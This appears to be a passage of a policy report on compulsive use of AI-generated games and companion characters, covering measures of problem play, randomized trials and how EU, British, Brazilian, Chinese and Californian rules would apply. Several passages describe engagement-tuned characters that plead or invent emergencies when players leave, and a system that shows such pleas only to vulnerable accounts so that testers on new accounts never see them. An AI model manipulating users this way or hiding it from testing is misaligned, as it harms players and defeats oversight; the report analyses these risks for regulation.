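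The MIT study randomly assigned 981 adults to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation, for four weeks. Questionnaires covered loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more tended to do worse on all four, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Among the randomly assigned conversation types, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence compared with open-ended ones, so measuring only one of these outcomes would have missed the opposite effect on the other.

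In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI's definition of the problem included attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is a closer measure of compulsive use than hours spent.

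False positives matter even more at such low rates. If 0.15% of users had the problem, and the software found 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, 45% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could greatly alter its figures. The company also sees only what people type, so it would not detect someone who chats until 4 a.m. and misses work but never mentions it.

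### Seven measures for generated games

No single measure is sufficient, but a generated game could combine several that cover players' control over their play and the consequences of playing. The set proposed below is based on the strengths and failures of older measures.

| Measure | Data needed | Likely error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play beyond the stated intention | Planned and actual stopping times | Players may set generous limits or happily change their minds | Low |
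| Failed attempts to stop | Removed limits, cancelled account closures, a monthly question | Logs miss attempts that the player keeps private | Low for logs, high if software reads conversations |
| Lost sleep | A morning question or a sleep tracker, with usual hours for comparison | People misjudge their sleep, and a baby or a night shift can also shorten it | High for tracker data |
| Displaced activities | A weekly question about plans the player dropped | Players may forget, or blame the game for plans they wanted to avoid | Moderate, since answers reveal family and work life |
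| Regret | A question the next morning | Low mood increases regret, and those who struggle may not answer | Moderate |
| Concentration of spending | Payment records and a rough income band | Rich enthusiasts look like cases, and spending elsewhere is missing | High |
| Response to a forced break | Play, mood and login attempts before and after a pause | Players may switch to another game or look forward to catching up | Low |

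The first measure turns an old survey question into something a game can log. The Internet Addiction Test asks how often people stay online longer than they intended, as *Depression, Gaming Disorder, and Internet Addiction in Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes. A game can ask for a stopping time before each session and calculate

overrun share = minutes played beyond the plan / total minutes played

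Asking the question may itself help people to stop, so results from players who set a time may not apply to those who don't.

The concentration of spending among players describes a game better than it describes any one player. For an individual, spending relative to income is more useful, as it was in the loot box surveys.

When a server outage or a pause scheduled by researchers forces a break, a player who is irritable all day and then plays through the night gives more cause for concern than one who goes for a walk. How people behave after longer breaks from gambling is unclear. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite a study in which online poker players spent less time and money for a year after self-exclusion. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* cites another in which people who returned spent as much as before.

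It makes sense to compare players with their own earlier weeks, because the average for an age group is a poor standard for any one player in it. *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* (Ballou) analysed 1.5 million hours of play by 3,768 adults and found that individuals differed far more than groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity.

Most of these measurements can be taken without anyone reading the player's conversations or watching the generated scenes. The player's device could calculate them and send researchers only weekly totals. Sleep and income data should be optional and kept away from the system that adapts the game.

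### One player's week

Tom, an invented player with an office job, enters his plans before playing and answers a short question the next morning.

| Day | Planned minutes | Minutes played | What Tom reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 65 | Glad he played |
| Tuesday | 60 | 210 | Regretted it, slept 2 hours less than usual |
| Wednesday | 0 | 45 | Regretted it, had wanted a night off |
| Thursday | 60 | 180 | Regretted it, skipped the gym, slept 1.5 hours less than usual |
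| Friday | 120 | 120 | Glad he played |
| Saturday | Servers down | 0 | Tried to log in once, then saw friends |
| Sunday | 180 | 190 | Glad he played |

He played for 13.5 hours, less than the average of 17.7 hours a week among the players in Ballou and colleagues' daily surveys, so a warning based on total time would not flag him.

The other measures are more informative. He planned 480 minutes and played 810, so his overrun share was 330/810, or 41%. He failed once to take a night off, lost 3.5 hours of sleep, dropped one planned activity and regretted three of six sessions. He also spent $15 on extra scenes, including $12 on Tuesday after his planned stopping time. However, he coped well with Saturday's outage and did not play extra on Sunday to make up for it.

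The trouble occurred on only three weeknights, a pattern that total hours would have hidden. One bad week doesn't indicate a disorder and could reflect a new game or stress at work. If the next two months looked the same, Tom would have good reason to take a full questionnaire or talk to someone.

### Removing a feature at random

The seven measures can show that players are struggling, but not which part of the game is responsible. Correlations are weak evidence of the cause because players choose their games and how they use them. For example, André and colleagues studied 85 adolescents in treatment for gaming disorder in Sweden. Those who played games with an upfront price had symptom scores about half a standard deviation lower, after adjusting for age, sex and some diagnoses. Free games may make symptoms worse, or teenagers with worse symptoms may prefer games they can start without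 asking a parent for money.

The same confusion could arise within a generated game. Suppose its characters plead with players who say goodbye. The players who see the most pleas might also play the longest past when they meant to stop, even if the pleas had no effect, because someone who struggles to leave says goodbye several times a night.

To find out whether the pleas cause overruns, the company could switch them off for a random half of its players. With enough players, the two groups would be similar on average in mood, income, free time and every other trait, measured or not. A lasting difference in overruns would be strong evidence that the pleas caused it. The analysis must include people who stop playing during the test, because a feature that drives away unhappy players would otherwise appear to make players happier.

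Everyday measures also make such a test feasible. If removing a feature cut the problem by a tenth, each group would need roughly the number of players shown in the table for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Outcome | With the feature | Without it | Players per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player overruns in one chosen session | 30% | 27% | 3,550 |
| Gaming disorder, diagnosed perfectly | 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
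| Positive result on the questionnaire described earlier | 6.5% | 6.35% | 420,000 |

A trial that used the questionnaire would need by far the most participants, because false positives hide most of the change. A practical trial would therefore use overruns as the main outcome and interview a smaller sample about harm.

Researchers would also need to track what players do after closing the game. If players without the pleas stop on time but then watch videos until 2 a.m., the overrun share will improve but their sleep will not.

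## Which regulatory tools would work on generated games

Most existing rules assume a product that works much the same way for everyone. A speed limit for slot machines assumes play is a series of separate spins, and a duty to publish odds assumes a list of prizes. Such rules can work on a personalized generative game only if the game has the feature they regulate.

| Tool | What it assumes | Does a generated game fit? |
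|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Payments go through an account | Yes |
| Time limit set before play, or a forced break | The company can time a session and interrupt it | Yes |
| Ban on paid random draws for minors | The game sells random draws | Only if it sells them |
| Age rating | All players get roughly the same content | No, though its payments and menus may be the same for everyone |
| Testing before release | People play the version that passed the test | Only until the model changes |
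| Published odds | A known list of prizes with fixed chances | Only if ordinary code picks the prizes |
| Minimum time per play | Play consists of separate events | No |
| Gambling licence | A stake and a prize | Not if players pay a flat fee and win nothing |

### Tools that carry over

Spending limits, time limits and breaks depend on an account and a clock, so they would work the same way on generated games as on other games. A generated game could handle breaks better than most games, because the model can end a scene a few minutes before the player reaches the limit. It could also build to a cliffhanger then, so a rule on breaks should cover the minutes before them. Few Australians used voluntary limits on gambling machines, so limits that are on by default would probably reach more players.

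Bans on selling random draws to minors would also work on generated games, but regulators would need to define which paid generations count as random draws. If a game charges for each generated scene, the player pays before seeing a result that varies by chance, as with a loot box. But so does someone who pays an AI service to design a birthday card. A court could read the EU's proposed term, "paid-for variable reward systems", as including or excluding per-scene charges. A clearer rule would count a paid generation as a random draw if the game deliberately makes some results rare, such as a golden dragon that appears once in 200 requests for a dragon.

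### Tools that need redesign

Age ratings for generated games can't be based on a sample of scenes, because one player may see a massacre and another no violence. A rating body could instead try to make the model produce violence or sexual content and base the rating on what it generates. It could rate payments, streaks and daily quests in the usual way, since these normally belong to the fixed part of the game. Lawmakers are already relying on ratings. The EU KIDS Act, a child-safety bill that the European Commission proposed in September 2026, names the PEGI rating system as a benchmark (Steininger, 2026, *EU Kids Act*).

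Testing before release is harder because nobody can inspect every scene in advance, but testers can take samples. If they say goodbye to a game's characters 3,000 times and no character pleads for them to stay, they can be 95% confident that pleading happens less than once in 1,000 goodbyes (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%).

That result holds only for the kind of account the testers used. A system that generates pleas only for players whose records suggest they will give in may never show one to a new account, however often the testers try. They would need accounts with long histories, including some that simulate players who struggle to stop. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model or its objective. A system that keeps learning during play has no fixed version to test, so a regulator would have to monitor it after release.

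Publishing odds does not work if a world model decides what is in a chest, because the model has no table of probabilities. The simplest solution is to require ordinary code to pick any random prize that the game sells, and to use the model only to show it. The company could then publish exact odds, and a test house could check them as it does for an online slot. For the rest of the game, it would be more useful to disclose the engagement objective, in words such as "This game chooses scenes that make you more likely to return tomorrow." Such a notice would probably have little effect on its own, since only about one in six Chinese loot box buyers said that published odds had led them to spend less.

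### Tools that fail

Britain requires at least 2.5 seconds between plays on slots, but a continuous game world has no separate plays to space out. Applying the rule to frames would reduce the game to a series of still images. A regulator could delay the characters' replies instead, but people gambled for longer when roulette was slower, and players who pay a flat fee risk losing time rather than more money. A minimum interval would make sense only for requests that cost money.

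The ban on celebrating losses as wins is also of little use in a game without stakes. Gambling law as a whole is of little use too, unless a generated game adds bets or prizes.

### One game under five sets of rules

*Harbour Nights* is a hypothetical game that costs €12 a month and has no other purchases. A language model plays the people of a harbour town, who remember the player and will talk about anything. Before each scene, the system drafts several plans and picks the one most likely to bring the player back the next day. Two of the players are aged 15 and 35.

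| Place | Main rules for the 15-year-old | Main rules for the 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| EU, in force | AI Act, if significant harm is likely | The same, but harder to apply |
| EU, proposed | Limits on addictive features and on characters' memory | An off switch for some features and easy cancellation |
| Britain | An age rating | General consumer law |
| Brazil | A ban on design that encourages compulsive use | No specific rule |
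| China | One hour of play on permitted days, plus rules on emotional dependence | Rules on dependence and a reminder after two hours |
| California | A reminder every three hours | A notice that the characters are AI, if people could mistake them for humans |

The EU's current consumer law offers little help, because urging people to stay online longer doesn't directly count as influencing a transaction, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). The Digital Services Act doesn't apply either, because each player's scenes are private.

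The KIDS Act would change this for the 15-year-old. It defines a video game as requiring a simulated environment, for play or entertainment, that responds visually to the user's input (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU Kids Act*). The definition doesn't require a game engine or fixed content, so *Harbour Nights* would qualify. According to AFJV's *EU Kids Act* (2026), the bill targets addictive features and misleading rewards, bans push notifications to minors during sleeping hours and requires tools for managing time. These duties would apply to every player unless the company had established that the player was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

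Article 14 of the bill goes further for AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except for safety (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

If the townspeople of *Harbour Nights* count as companions, the game would have to erase their memories of the 15-year-old every evening. That would weaken the strongest candidate for a new route to compulsive use, along with much of the game's appeal. Article 14 also bars games from switching on an embedded companion automatically or displaying it prominently. Legislators were probably thinking of a chatbot in a side menu, and it is hard to see how the rule would work in a game built around its characters.

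Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models. The company could therefore remove the characters' memory and still choose every scene to bring the 15-year-old back to the game, unless the bill's rules on addictive game features prohibited that.

The 35-year-old would depend on the Digital Fairness Act, which would let players turn off features such as streaks but may not let them turn off the tuning. The European Commission also wants people to be able to cancel any subscription online in a few clicks, which would help someone who had decided to quit. Sibony and colleagues say the act recognizes that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not just from age or disability. A player who had just lost a partner might therefore have a stronger case than other adults.

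Britain has the fewest tools that would work on generated games. Its gambling rules apply only to games with a stake and a prize, and the industry's loot box principles apply only to games with loot boxes. The country has announced a ban on social media for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*), but it would probably not cover games that people play alone.

Of the rules already in force, Brazil's Digital ECA applies most directly to the 15-year-old. According to Mayer Brown, it bans manipulative design, including features that encourage compulsive use. The company would also have to link the account to a guardian and assess the game's impact on minors. The law applies even if players don't pay for a prize, so charging a flat fee wouldn't exempt the company, but it protects only minors.

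China's rules on human-like AI are the only ones in the table that address emotional dependence among adults, assuming the final version keeps the draft's terms. China's regulator also reviews a game's content before licensing it for sale, but this too assumes that the content will stay the same. California's rules would require the game to interrupt the 15-year-old every three hours but would not regulate the choice of scenes.

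The gap is therefore widest for adults. Outside China, no rule now in force in these places clearly stops *Harbour Nights* from using the 35-year-old's record to choose scenes that make quitting harder. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing so.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, and two of its bans could cover a tuned game. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

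The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour.

One example of a banned practice in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 is a game that uses AI to analyse each child's behaviour and then creates personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. *Harbour Nights* is close to this example, but it would be a harder case because it selects scenes and has no special system of rewards. The guidelines also don't bind the courts.

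Adults have less protection. Struggling to stop playing doesn't automatically place someone in one of the vulnerable groups, although a player with a diagnosed disorder could argue that it is a disability. Otherwise, adults have to rely on the ban on manipulation. Choosing a scene because the player will like it is ordinary personalization, but having a character invent an emergency whenever the player says goodbye is much closer to deception.

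Significant harm is the hardest part to prove, and Osborne Clarke calls it a high threshold that authorities would have to assess case by case. A regulator would need evidence that the technique changed what players did and that this change was likely to harm them seriously. The companion app experiment by De Freitas and colleagues provides evidence of a change in behavior, but the extra minute or so it measured is far from significant harm.

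Months of lost sleep or a lost job could qualify, and the act's preamble recognizes harm that accumulates over time. Such harm appears slowly, though, and has many possible causes. A randomized test could separate the game's effect from other causes, but a test that counted cases of gaming disorder would need so many players that only the company could easily run it.

The best evidence for an Article 5 case would therefore be the company's own records. If they showed that a new feature made minors sleep less, and the company released it anyway, the regulator would have a strong argument. Without such records, Article 5 is likely to apply only in extreme cases.

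### Rules for the tuning itself

EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) argues that existing EU laws deal with visible unfairness, such as misleading terms, but do little about the profiling behind it. Four tools would directly address the tuning of games to individual players.

A ban on engagement objectives for minors would prohibit companies from training or tuning a system to increase a child's playing time, return visits or spending. The policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) calls for a broader ban on design that structurally subjects users to a company's interests. Every company wants its customers to come back, so the broader ban would leave honest developers unsure which designs are allowed, while a list of forbidden targets is easier to follow.

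A ban on targeting playing time is also easier to get around, because a company could target "scenes completed" instead. If a scene takes 12 minutes, five more scenes a week add an hour of play. An auditor could compare the system's choices with random choices from the same set of scenes to see whether the system's choices keep children playing longer. But children also stay longer for scenes they enjoy, so the auditor should look mainly at play beyond the time the children had planned.

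Audits of objectives and experiment logs would show what a company was trying to increase and what it knew. The auditor would read the code that scores each option and a register of every test on players. One invented entry for *Harbour Nights* might look like this:

| Version | Returned the next day | Played past their planned time | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene ends quietly | 41% | 22% | No |
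| A character ends the scene with a question | 43% | 27% | Yes |

The company raised return visits by two percentage points but also raised overruns by five. An auditor could find this in an afternoon, but nobody outside the company could learn it by playing the game.

Companies could get around a duty to keep logs by no longer recording overruns, so they would also need a duty to measure them. Written risk assessments are a poor substitute for this data. Albert, Sax and Helberger report that the three rounds platforms have published under the Digital Services Act mostly avoid the risks of engagement-based design and focus on users who post illegal content. They want companies to bear the burden of proof when there are signs of an unfair practice. For *Harbour Nights*, a rise in overruns after an update could be such a sign, and the company would have to explain it and hand over the evidence.

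AFJV reports that the KIDS Act would require very large platforms to show that their services are safe by design and to have an independent auditor assess new features. A generated game with a few hundred thousand players would be too small to fall under these requirements.

Giving researchers access to telemetry would let them check the company's conclusions. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, and a similar right could cover large games. The data should include age bands, since the data used to study China's playing-time limits did not separate children from adults. Conversations should be excluded because most measures of compulsive use don't require them.

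A duty to test for harm would require companies to look for it before most players are exposed. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) recommends treating AI companions as a public health matter. It contrasts the light oversight of technology with that of drugs, which take roughly nine years to reach the market, and medical devices, which take about seven. Few would impose such a long wait on a game whose model changes every few months. The harm may also emerge only through many innocuous conversations, as Roeingh notes, so a short test before launch could easily miss it.

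A gradual release suits generated games better. The company would give a new feature to a random 5% of players, compare their overruns and sleep with other players' for a month, and expand the release only if the results were acceptable. Games companies already release features this way to measure revenue. In a game with 100,000 players, the 5% group would have 5,000 people, enough to detect a rise in overruns from 27% to 30%, but a game with 2,000 players would have only 100 people in the group, which is far too few.

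Audits and gradual testing look like the best place to start, because both would work for adults as well as children and would produce evidence that nobody has today. For minors, a ban on engagement objectives would also be reasonable even before that evidence is available, since companies could still make games that children enjoy.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has shown that generated games cause more compulsive use than other games, so new rules may address a problem that doesn't exist. Osborne Clarke makes a similar argument about addictive design in general. It warns that blanket bans would restrict legitimate features, and it prefers guidance and better enforcement of existing law. The lack of evidence is a strong argument against banning generated games or limiting adults' playing time, but a much weaker one against requiring logging and testing, which would help show whether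 there is a problem. Those requirements could also expire after a few years if the results were reassuring.

A law that banned writers from using cliffhangers would be censorship. A rule on engagement objectives would still let a writer end every chapter with one, but would apply when a system studies a particular child's record and picks the ending that will keep that child up. American courts might still object on free-speech grounds. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept a block on a California requirement that companies assess whether their online products could expose children to harmful content, because it made companies judge speech on the state's behalf. A duty to measure overruns and sleep would have a better chance, since it requires no opinion about the story, but no court has tested one.

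**Age checks and privacy.** Rules for minors can force everyone to prove their age. Under the KIDS Act, adults might have to do this before they can use characters with a memory. The Commission is developing a tool that confirms someone's age band without revealing their identity, according to AFJV, and Brazil's preliminary guidelines ban the use of age-check data for other purposes. From January 2027, a Californian law is due to make operating systems send apps an age bracket based on what the account holder entered at setup. This reveals little, but a child with a parent's old tablet may be classed as an adult. Only giving all players the same protection avoids these problems completely, which is another reason to prefer rules on testing and logs.

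**Costs for small studios.** About 80% of games companies in the EU are small or very small, and Alexandersson notes that the KIDS Act does not exempt them. He cites campaigner Ross Scott's estimate that compliance would cost $300,000 to $500,000 in the first year and $200,000 to $350,000 a year after that. These figures are rough at best, because Scott opposes the burden and gave them in a video, but the Commission's own analysis contains no amounts to compare them with. By his estimate, the first year would cost a studio with $1 million in revenue 30% to 50% of that revenue, and a publisher with $5 billion at most 0.01%.

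The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that even studios without aggressive sales tactics would have to pay for legal reviews, and that those outside the EU would need a legal representative there. The Commission included small companies in the KIDS Act because they can harm children too. That justifies applying simple bans to every company, since not sending notifications at night, for example, costs little. But a small studio has too few players for tests to produce useful results, so lawmakers could require tests only above a certain number of players, and make suppliers of world models and characters test the parts that many studios share.

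**Play moving elsewhere.** People may leave regulated games for foreign services or for models that run on their own computers. Decart and Etched published the weights of a small version of Oasis, their imitation of *Minecraft*, and regulators cannot make a downloaded model pause. But when someone runs a model privately, no company is watching them play and adjusting the next scene to bring them back. Some people could still lose control because the game gives them whatever they ask for, and rules on how companies tune games would not help them.

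Foreign services that keep tuning their games for retention are the greater worry. App stores and payment companies could block some of them, and the Scottish Games Network expects the big stores to apply the EU's rules worldwide rather than maintain separate versions. Websites that take payment in cryptocurrency would be harder to reach. Britain's 2021 rules on slots did not visibly push players towards illegal sites, which is mildly encouraging.
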